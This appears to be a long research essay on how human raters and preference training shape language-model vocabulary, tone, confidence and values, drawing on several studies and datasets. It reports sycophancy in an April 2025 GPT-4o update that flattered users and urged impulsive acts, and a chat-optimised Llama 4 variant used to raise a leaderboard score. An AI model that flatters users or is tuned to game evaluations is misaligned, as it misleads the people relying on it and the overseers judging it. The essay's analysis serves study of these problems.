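Ugwuanyi, a linguist at the University of Nigeria, used the NOW corpus, a large collection of online news, to check the theory's claim about English. "Delve into" appeared 1.47 to 1.69 times per million words a year from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023 and 4.38 in 2024. The phrase was most frequent in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top countries.

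This weakens the idea that "delve" is distinctively Nigerian, but it doesn't quite refute Hern, who compared Nigeria with England and the United States. Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still rank above those two countries. News is also a different register from business English. Since the word became about three times as common after ChatGPT's release, a comparison of countries that includes those years may partly reflect where journalists use ChatGPT.

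Juzek and Ward looked at the same question in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different national varieties, and found no sign that their 21 words were especially common in any of them. However, most of the collections have only about a million words, so a real twofold difference in the frequency of a word as rare as "delve" could easily go unnoticed. Suppose "delve" occurs 1.5 times per million words in one variety and three times in another. If the occurrences are independent, a million-word sample will contain three or more of them about 19% of the time in the first variety and only about 58% of the time in the second.

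The corpus evidence better fits a version of the theory in which Asian rather than African raters favored "delve." Half of the InstructGPT raters who gave a nationality were from South or Southeast Asia, and the countries where "delve into" is most frequent in the news are also in Asia. If many of ChatGPT's trainers came from the same places, they might have favored the word. Nobody has tested this version either, and the first of two experiments by Juzek and Ward provides evidence against it.

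### Asking raters directly

In the 2024 experiment, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, the research website that de Langis and colleagues also used. Each participant chose between pairs of abstracts about the same paper. In the pairs of interest, GPT-3.5 had written both abstracts, one with at least three of the 21 overused words and one with none. If raters' taste explained the overuse, participants should have preferred the abstracts with the overused words.

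In the 607 judgments of these pairs that remained after the researchers discarded careless responses, participants slightly favored the abstracts without the words, by a margin that chance could explain. When "delve" appeared in an abstract's first sentence, participants chose the plainer version about 58% of the time. They were close to evenly split on the other pairs. By then "delve" was notorious, and the researchers suspected that some participants had learned to distrust it. They also thought that forcing words such as "surpasses" into abstracts where they didn't fit had made those abstracts worse.

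A comparison of two Llama 2 models from Meta gave contrary evidence. The base model had only gone through pretraining, while the chat model had also gone through fine-tuning and RLHF. Juzek and Ward measured how predictable abstracts were to each model using per-word entropy, which is lower for more predictable text. The base model scored human abstracts at 1.616 and GPT-3.5's at 1.633, almost the same. The chat model scored them at 1.051 and 0.886, so the AI-written abstracts were noticeably more predictable to it. Something in the later training had moved it toward that style. But the abstracts differed in more than the 21 words under study, so the test can't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

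In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B and had each model continue them. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the tuned model's, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors had. The overuse therefore arose after pretraining. Meta's later training included instruction tuning, safety training and Direct Preference Optimization on human preferences. The researchers consider preference learning the most plausible cause, though the comparison doesn't separate its effect from those of the other steps.

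They then scored each word by how much its use had grown:

`word score = (rate in tuned model / rate in base model - 1) / 10`

"Underscore" scores about 2.8, while "of", whose use grew by only 2%, scores 0.002. An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores. The tuned model wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. The researchers discarded versions that were too long or too short, or that contained any of the 21 notorious words. They then picked 30 pairs with similar lengths and very different scores, in which the higher-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones 1.7. Both versions in a pair came from the same model and keywords, so neither had awkward words forced into it.

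The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, 90% in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. The researchers excluded 187 people, most for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 judgments, participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time. According to a chi-square test, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if participants had chosen at random.

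That test treats every judgment as independent, although each person made up to 20 judgments and each pair received about 135. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and pairs, and reported its estimate of 52.4% as highly significant, with a z-score of 33.2. But that z-score compares 52.4% with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is not significant by the usual standard. The preference may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

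A 52.4% preference for a style, if real, could still matter. Under the formula for RLHF's optimum, it would raise the share of answers with that style from 1% to about 55% at a beta of 0.02, but only to 1.6% at a beta of 0.2.

The experiments support the claim that training after pretraining changes a model's vocabulary, and give modest support to the claim that it does so through raters' preferences. They don't support the claim that dialect matters, because the 2025 participants were all from the Global South, with no British or American group for comparison, and the pairs excluded "delve" itself. Juzek and Ward leave open whether raters' age, location, dialect or task explains the preference. Nearly all the overused words were becoming more common before ChatGPT, and raters tend to be young, so the raters may have been ahead of a change already under way.

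They also suggest that raters skimming unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the vocabulary would have more to do with the vendors' time limits than with raters' nationality. A rater with too little time to check summaries of a medical trial may reward the one that sounds like a journal. The labeling instructions may also favor such words. Ugwuanyi cites interviews by Wang and colleagues (2022) with annotators in six countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, who felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms. "Delve" would easily meet such rules, since it is standard and rather formal English.

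Later models make a fixed dialect an even less likely cause. When Juzek and Ward repeated their word counts with GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, forms of "delve" dropped from about 218 per million words to 42, while forms of "underscore" rose from about 89 to more than 2,700. OpenAI may have intervened, raters may have reacted to the mockery of "delve", or the difference may come partly from the method, as the researchers acknowledge. A theory based on Nigerian English would need a separate explanation for the rise of "underscore".

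### Distress as a possible influence

Working conditions could also affect tone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that distressed raters may come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user without conditions, and put off giving advice. The distress could come from comparing answers to prompts about self-harm or abuse, or carry over from another job, such as labeling violent content. In their example, distressed raters make a fifth of the judgments and are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating answer, which shifts an even split between two answers to 53 to 47.

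Hiring more raters might not make measurements of the shift more accurate. If raters work in groups of 200 that each share a vendor, a schedule and the same upsetting material, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters would.

One person can do both kinds of work. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who annotated pornography for eight hours a day and then worked a second job as the human behind AI sex bots, switching personas as an algorithm directed. But the account doesn't show that his messages trained a model, or that the first job changed how he wrote in the second.

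The hypothesis is untested, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the validating style should be strongest when users are distressed or lonely and near its ordinary level on neutral questions, whereas a general preference for warmth would raise it everywhere. An outsider could check for that pattern, but finding it wouldn't prove the cause, because a company might deliberately train its assistant to comfort people in distress. A more direct test is whether individual raters favor validation more as they see more upsetting material, but only developers and vendors have the records to run it.

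## Rater pools compared on the traits they reward

The dispute over "delve" is hard to settle partly because nobody has asked raters from different countries to judge the same text. The evidence on tone and hedging is better because several public datasets record which of two answers people preferred. Researchers can apply the same measure to each dataset and check whether different rater pools reward the same style.

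*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced free software for comparing the traits that rater pools reward. The paper has since been revised to cover models from 2026. The software uses a list of 40 traits, such as being more polite or making more confident statements. For each pair of answers and each trait, a language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) marks the answer that shows the trait more, or reports that the trait doesn't separate them. The software then counts how often the raters chose the marked answer.

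It combines two quantities. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model could mark one answer over the other. Kappa measures how much more often than chance the raters chose the marked answer. The model sees the answers in random order, so chance agreement is 50%:

`kappa = (agreement - 0.5) / 0.5`

`strength = kappa × relevance`

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and one answer is politer than the other in 400 of them. Raters chose the politer answer in 260 of those 400, or 65%. Kappa is then 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.30, relevance is 0.40, and the strength is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. A strength of 0 means the trait doesn't help predict the raters' choices, and a negative strength means they tended to choose the answer with less of the trait.

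If the answers instead differ in politeness in only 100 pairs, but raters choose the politer one 95% of the time, kappa is 0.90 and the strength is 0.09. These raters care much more about politeness, but the strength is lower because the candidate answers seldom differed in politeness. Strength therefore depends on the answers as well as the raters. The share of choices that went to the marked answer, which can be calculated from kappa, is closer to what people usually mean by a rater's taste.

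### Arena voters, MultiPref raters and PRISM participants

Findeis and colleagues compared three pools. Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public put a question to two models and vote for the better answer, and the researchers used 10,000 of its English conversations from the summer of 2024. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers judged by experts, non-experts and a model, but the table includes only the human raters. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations on controversial or value-laden subjects, with detailed information about the participants. Each table cell gives the strength, followed by the approximate share of choices that went to the answer with more of the trait, calculated from the published kappas.

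| The answer that... | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 0.16 (58%) | 0.34 (68%) | 0.26 (64%) |
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 (62%) | 0.23 (75%) | 0.09 (73%) |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 (62%) | 0.06 (65%) | 0.10 (61%) |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | -0.05 (41%) | 0.01 (53%) | -0.01 (48%) |
| is more polite | 0.01 (51%) | 0.14 (71%) | 0.15 (63%) |
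| is friendlier | 0.02 (53%) | 0.12 (71%) | 0.09 (62%) |
| uses more casual language | 0.02 (60%) | 0.01 (60%) | -0.05 (35%) |
| refuses to answer | -0.05 (13%) | 0.01 (59%) | -0.05 (34%) |

All three pools liked long, structured, confident answers. They chose the more confident answer at similar rates, 61 to 65% of the time. When two answers differed in structure, PRISM participants chose the more structured one 73% of the time, compared with 62% for Arena voters. Strength alone gives the opposite ranking, with the preference for structure nearly twice as strong among Arena voters, but the answers differed in structure in 71% of Arena pairs and only 20% of PRISM pairs.

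Preferences about tone varied more between pools. Arena voters were indifferent to politeness and nearly indifferent to friendliness, while MultiPref's raters chose the politer or friendlier answer about 70% of the time. PRISM participants preferred polite, formal language and disliked casual language. These differences may not come only from the raters, because the pools also discussed different topics and judged answers from different models. Someone asking about a divisive moral question may want a more careful manner than someone asking for help with a spreadsheet.

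The prompts' subject matter probably explains much of the variation in the last row as well. Arena voters chose a refusal about one time in eight, but MultiPref's raters chose one more often than not. Some of MultiPref's prompts came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, which includes red-teamers' requests, and a refusal is often the better answer to those.

The scores also depend on the model that marks the traits. Two of the researchers labeled 101 Arena pairs by hand for ten traits. When both they and Gemini saw a difference in a trait, they agreed on which answer had more of it 88% of the time on average, with 95% agreement for length and 84% for confidence. The two researchers agreed with each other on only 67% of the pairs they both thought differed in confidence. The ten traits did not include admitted uncertainty. The researchers also had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, mark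 answers by newer assistants. Among the traits they examined most closely, its marks differed most from Gemini's on casual language. The PRISM raters' preference for less casual answers is therefore one of the less certain results.

The software also scores each trait separately, whereas Sharma and colleagues' regression on Anthropic's data weighed all its features together. As a result, a trait can get credit that belongs to another. Long answers tend to be more structured and to contain more examples, so the table can't show whether raters liked the length, the structure or the examples. None of the 40 traits covers whether an answer claims or denies having feelings or opinions. The closest is the use of "I", "we" and "you", which had a strength of 0.12 in MultiPref and roughly zero in the other two datasets.

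### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo on the same pairs

Of the three datasets, only MultiPref can be used to compare raters on the same prompts and answers. Two experts, two non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers. Findeis and colleagues sorted these judgments into five sets, each covering all the pairs.

| The answer that... | Experts (two sets) | Non-experts (two sets) | GPT-4 Turbo |
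|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

All five sets favored the same traits, and expertise changed only how strongly. When the answers differed in length, experts chose the longer one about 66% of the time, non-experts about 69% and GPT-4 Turbo about 70%. The largest gap between any two sets on any trait was 0.08, for length. Sets from the same type of rater differed by at most 0.02, so the difference between experts and non-experts is unlikely to be due to chance in who judged which pair.

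The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler cues than experts do, and that the model may rely on them most. This would fit Juzek and Ward's idea that raters skimming unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality. Alternatively, experts may have disagreed with one another more for reasons unrelated to the 40 traits, which would weaken every score even if experts and non-experts judged by the same rules. The scores would also weaken if experts rejected longer answers because they noticed mistakes, which developers pay them to catch.

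RLHF could widen this seemingly small gap. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are long, that raters' taste for length is the only thing that matters, and that beta is 0.2. Under the earlier formula for the optimum, training on the experts' choices would raise the share of long answers to about 76%, and training on the non-experts' choices would raise it to about 87%. The assistant would become wordy either way, so a developer who wants short answers would have to do more than hire better-qualified raters.

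Like the human raters, GPT-4 Turbo preferred long, formatted answers, and its preference was slightly stronger. Because the model has no nationality, age or first language, this suggests the preference doesn't depend on belonging to a particular group. The model's ratings aren't independent evidence, though, because OpenAI had trained it partly on human preferences.

### The dislike of uncertainty

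Arena voters chose the answer that admitted more uncertainty only about 41% of the time. If a developer trained on choices like these at a beta of 0.2, such admissions would drop from 10% of answers to less than 2%. This seems at odds with InstructGPT, whose researchers complained in 2022 that it hedged too much and suspected this was because they had told raters to reward humility.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the origin of overconfidence in AI assistants. In 2023, they gave nine assistants from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic exam questions, usually with instructions to show how certain they were. Most of the assistants used confident phrases such as "I'm certain" more often than doubtful ones such as "I'm not sure". Of the answers with a confident phrase, 47% were wrong.

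To find where the confidence came from, the researchers compared three OpenAI models from successive stages of training. The pretrained model and the one also trained on demonstrations used more doubtful phrases than confident ones. The third, text-davinci-003, had gone through RLHF and used more confident phrases than doubtful ones. Meta's Llama 2 models changed in the same direction between pretraining and the finished chat versions. This suggests that preference training made the models sound more confident, although OpenAI may also have changed other things between its three models.

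The researchers then used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of X?" Each reply was just a phrase like "I think it's". Plain statements averaged 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and doubtful phrases -1.86. If these scores work like the ones in the earlier formula, the reward model predicted that raters would prefer a plain statement to a doubtful one more than 99% of the time.

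The data used to train the reward model is less extreme. Zhou and colleagues examined four of its training datasets, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, and found phrases expressing doubt in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts expressing doubt 9% less often than plain ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The raters seem to have liked plain statements and mildly disliked any comment on how sure the writer was, especially expressions of doubt.

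Some of the gap between the training data and the reward model's scores may come from the test. "I think it's" adds nothing to an answer about a capital city, but the training data includes long answers in which a qualifier might be accurate. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so some of the preferences did not come from people.

These findings contradict the 2022 report less directly than they seem to. The InstructGPT researchers were describing answers that listed several possibilities instead of settling a question, which a model can do without writing "I'm not sure". Zhou and colleagues counted particular phrases in answers to multiple-choice questions. Text-davinci-003, a later model in the InstructGPT line, could have shown both behaviors.

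The two accounts also involve different instructions. If Ouyang and colleagues were right about the humility instruction, it overcame a mild dislike of doubt that raters would otherwise have shown. That would be strong evidence that labeling instructions strongly affect what raters reward, but neither study can confirm it. Anthropic had also told its workers to reward humility on important questions, and its data is among the four datasets that Zhou and colleagues combined, but they published no separate figure for it.

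More recent data suggests that not all rater pools dislike admitted uncertainty. PRISM participants were close to neutral about it, and MultiPref's raters slightly favored it. The Arena result may partly reflect voters' dislike of refusals, because an assistant that declines a request often does so by describing its limits. Findeis and colleagues also compared ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with GPT-4o and found little difference in how often they admitted uncertainty, with all ten strengths between -0.06 and 0.02.

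Raters who prefer answers without expressions of doubt may not realize that readers take those answers as confident. In an experiment with 25 people in the United States, Zhou and colleagues showed participants only the beginning of an assistant's reply to a hard question about a capital city. People chose to rely on the assistant nearly 90% of the time when the reply began with a confident phrase, and almost as often when it began with "The answer is". When it began with doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A pool that merely prefers answers without qualifiers can therefore train an assistant to sound sure of everything.

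### Five countries and 21 similar models

The datasets so far can't show how much nationality matters, because they also differ in many other ways. A survey by researchers at Meta, reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), is better suited to the question. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each sample to the national population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or advice on talking to one's mother, and picked the reply they preferred for each. They chose according to their own taste, whereas OpenAI's contractors were hired partly because they agreed with the company's researchers.

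The researchers chose the replies to differ in values. Most sets varied along one of two scales from research on world values. One runs from tradition, religion and authority to reason and individual choice, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression and tolerance. Each of these sets had a reply from each end of the scale, a balanced one, and the default answer of Llama 3.3, one of Meta's models. These values also affect how an assistant sounds. For example, it might tell someone struggling with a loss that their faith will bring them strength, or that healing takes time.

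People's choices varied widely within every country, but the overall patterns in the five countries were similar. Knowing that a rater was Brazilian or French was little help in predicting which replies they would pick. The researchers suggest that this is because the requests were everyday ones. The two scales came from questions about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride, on which countries do differ, and a survey about those subjects might have found larger differences between countries.

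Some of the variation within countries must be chance. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on each scale. About 14 of a person's 20 requests concerned the two scales, or roughly seven each if they were equally common. Someone who picked at random among the three written replies would average about 0.5 in the long run, but over only seven choices the average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.15. Random choices can therefore look like a moderate preference for traditional or secular replies, though they would seldom produce a score near either end of the scale.

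Zhang and colleagues also gave the requests to 21 leading language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers fell on the side of reason and self-expression, in a region that covered only 41% of the people's scores. Sampling more answers from the same model added little variety. When a model wrote four answers to a request, about as many as raters usually see, at least one leaned toward tradition only 15% of the time on average, and at least one leaned toward security 30% of the time.

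A varied rater pool can produce a uniform dataset when the model rarely writes the answers some raters prefer. Suppose a model writes four answers to each of 1,000 requests, and for about 850 of the requests, none of the answers leans toward tradition. In those cases, a rater who always prefers the more traditional answer has to choose on other grounds, such as length or formatting, and may make the same choices as a rater who always prefers the more secular one. A developer could recruit equal numbers of both kinds of rater and still learn very little about how their preferences differ.

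The researchers demonstrated the problem with PRISM, whose 1,500 participants chose among answers from 21 models. They replaced these choices with GPT-4o's, which always favored the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition, so there was no doubt that the rater had a firm preference. They then trained two Llama models on the new choices in several ways, including Direct Preference Optimization. The trained models expressed the value only about as often as the originals, winning close to half of the comparisons.

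Next, they kept the same prompts and judge but changed the answers, asking a single Llama model to write four at once that represented diverse values. With these candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so its mistakes could have carried over. But this was also true of the failed attempts, so the difference in results came from the candidate answers.

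The same problem affects the comparison of the three pools. The candidate answers they rated differed in length in about 95% of pairs, but in emoji use in only 1 or 2%. The pools may therefore seem alike partly because raters had many chances to agree about length and few to disagree about anything else. Changing the raters has less effect when the available answers vary less.

Zhang and colleagues used the new way of writing candidates to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. A labeling platform recruited the raters and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, compared with the median of $15 that US data workers reported in the union survey. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers. Each prompt in PRISM and in Anthropic's data had only one rater.

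### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters whose choices change from day to day may make a pool look diverse. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded preferences aren't real preferences, because people asked for an opinion will give one even if they have none. In PRISM, where raters scored answers from 1 to 100, they found 683 pairs of scores that the same rater had given to identical or nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or about 20%.

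One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The answer is friendly and harmless, and there is little else to judge. Another person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West was a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as the rater forming an opinion on the spot, since the reply could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind. This would matter for hedging, because OpenAI's 2022 guidelines had asked for neutral replies on contested subjects.

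The researchers also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. More consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests.

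A developer who discards inconsistent raters to improve quality would end up with data that treats more requests as harmful. An assistant trained on that data would presumably refuse or add warnings more often, even though the labeling instructions hadn't changed. Nobody has trained a model with and without this filtering to check, and the researchers leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

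Consistent raters don't necessarily have better judgment. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so the scale may explain some of the link between consistency and severity. The raters were also scoring harm, so it's unknown how much the same filtering would shift ratings of warmth or enthusiasm, although the scores for "Hello" suggest that people's judgments of small talk can be very unstable.

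Raters' demographics, ideology and psychology explained little or none of their inconsistency. A developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting from one country or age group, and could detect it only by asking raters the same question twice.

### Background, task and instructions

Nationality and occupation don't seem to largely determine what raters reward. In MultiPref, changing the raters while keeping the answers fixed changed the results by at most 0.08. Between datasets, where the prompts, answers, instructions and people all differ, the strength for concise answers varied by 0.20, from -0.29 in MultiPref to -0.09 on Chatbot Arena. This comparison is imperfect because MultiPref varied expertise and not nationality, but Meta's survey used the same replies in translation across five countries and found broadly the same tastes in all of them.

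This makes a theory like the one about "delve" less plausible for tone and hedging. Raters' backgrounds could still affect their judgments on contested subjects, where people's values differ most and an assistant's hedging draws the most complaints. To detect such an effect, a developer would need a varied pool and candidate answers that disagree with each other.

The task seems to affect which traits raters reward more than the raters' background does. Whether raters tolerate a refusal, for example, seems to depend heavily on what the user asked for. Expertise seems to matter more than background but less than task, since expert raters still preferred longer and more heavily formatted responses, though less strongly.

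The effect of instructions is the hardest to judge from these datasets, because none of the comparisons had raters with different instructions judge the same answers. The finished models provide the clearest sign that developers can override a pool's taste. All three pools liked longer answers, and Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat, a 2025 ChatGPT model, was somewhat wordier than GPT-4o. But its successor, GPT-5.1-Chat, gave the shorter answer more than nine times in ten when compared with GPT-4o. If OpenAI's raters also preferred longer answers, something else in the training outweighed that preference. OpenAI might have changed its instructions, its prompts or the reward itself, but we can't tell which from measurements of the finished model. A sixth set of MultiPref judgments, from raters told to prefer the shortest adequate answer, would at least show how much a single instruction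 can reduce the preference for length.

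## Users and public voters as raters: GPT-4o and Llama 4 in 2025

Users who click the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT or vote on Chatbot Arena do much the same job as paid raters, but without labeling instructions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people. The same month, Meta promoted a Chatbot Arena score for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but the version that earned the score was much chattier than the one Meta released.

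### The update that flattered people

OpenAI started rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

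OpenAI trains updates to GPT-4o with several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct, safe or consistent with the Model Spec, and others measure whether users like it. The company chooses how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

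A simple formula shows how a new signal can do this even if it never outweighs the old one. Let v be the share of the total weight that goes to the clicks:

`total reward = (1 - v) × primary signal + v × thumbs signal`

Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.8 points higher. Before this training, 10% of the model's answers are flattering, and beta is 0.2. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

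| Weight on the thumbs signal (v) | Lead of the candid answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 6% |
| 0.5 | -0.15 | 19% |

In the middle row, candor still gets the higher total reward, but flattery is more than six times as common as in the first row. The weight has the same role as the one DeepMind put on Sparrow's rules. If a developer adds a second measure of what people like and changes nothing else, any rule that opposes popular taste has less influence on the reward.

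A click is also a less informed judgment than a comparison, because the user normally sees only one answer. Someone told that quitting their job is a brave decision can approve without seeing an answer that asks about their savings. Ratings come only from users who choose to click.

The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause of the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and added fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It found cases where memory made the flattery worse, but no evidence that memory increased it broadly. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the signal's effect directly.

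OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". It described thumbs data as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, while the later post called the reward signal an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in training in some other way, but outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

### Why the tests passed it

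Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on trials by its own experts, and an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. The update generally did well on the automated evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that decided launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

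The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up clicks. If users liked being flattered, flattery would raise both the model's reward in training and its score in the test.

The expert testers came closest to noticing the sycophancy, though none explicitly flagged it. Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. OpenAI described these testers as experienced model designers who had internalized the Model Spec, which makes them the closest equivalent here to raters with labeling instructions. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable numbers, and it launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

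In this case, instructed judgment was better than popular approval. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had reported how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, because testers who object to every change of tone will sometimes be right.

OpenAI said afterward that it would treat problems with personality, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. These steps would give the company back some control over the default personality. It also planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities because no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

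### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, as an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download it. Meta's launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 4*, cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417" on Chatbot Arena. The Elo rating summarizes how often a model wins votes against others. But the experimental version was a different model from the one people could download.

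Findeis and colleagues measured the difference with answers from the experimental version that the Arena's operators had published. They gave the released version the same prompts and compared the two sets of answers using the strength score from their study of rater pools. Here, a score near 1 means the experimental version nearly always showed more of the trait.

| The experimental version's answer... | Strength |
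|---|---|
| is longer | 0.97 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.96 |
| is more enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| uses more "I", "we" and "you" | 0.94 |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | -0.03 |
| has a more avoidant tone | -0.07 |
| follows the requested format more strictly | -0.14 |
| uses more formal language | -0.37 |

A strength of 0.95 means that the experimental version was more enthusiastic in at least 95% of all pairs. The score doesn't measure how much more enthusiastic it was, since a single exclamation mark could decide a pair. Even so, raters or users who saw only the experimental version would have described a different assistant from those who saw only the other. Tone changed almost completely, but hedging barely changed. The extra pronouns might mean that the assistant talked about itself more, but none of the measured traits covered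 what it claimed to be.

The experimental version also followed formatting requests slightly less well. A model that tends to answer with friendly essays may write one even when the user asks for a list of five words.

Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it had experimented with many variants and optimized this one for chat. It also reports that the Arena didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled the model "Experimental". But the Arena's operators wrote, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to optimize for human preference. They released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests for public inspection and promised to change their policies. When they scored the downloadable version, it did worse than several older models, including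 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AiNews reported.

The published statements establish that Meta optimized the chatty Maverick for human preference, but not that the Arena's voters made it chatty. Meta could have trained it on Arena votes, on paid raters' comparisons, or on both. It could also have built several variants and entered the most popular one.

That last route would let voters shape a model's personality even if the developer never trained on their votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes undisclosed private testing on the Arena, which lets a company try out models and report only some of the scores. It also argues that unequal access to the site's data helps companies overfit to the Arena. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for.

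Some of the benefit of testing many variants is luck. If each variant gets 1,000 votes, the Arena's current minimum, the win rate of a model that wins half its contests has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If a company tests ten equally good variants, the top scorer's win rate will on average be about 2.4 points too high. But if the variants differ in style, choosing the winner also selects the style that voters liked.

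### Correcting votes for style and tone

The Arena's operators already knew that voters rewarded style. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. The site ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, except that it gives a strength to each model instead of a score to each answer. The correction adds terms for style:

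`P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A - strength of B + sum of weight × style difference)`

The style features were length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The length difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so a 20-token gap is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. When the regression attributes part of a win to length, less of that win counts toward the model's strength.

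Length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones. The table gives each tone's record against neutral answers and its weight in a regression that also includes length, formatting and emojis.

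| Tone of the answer | Wins against a neutral answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | 0.029 |
| Positive | 59% | 0.015 |
| Neutral | n/a | -0.026 |
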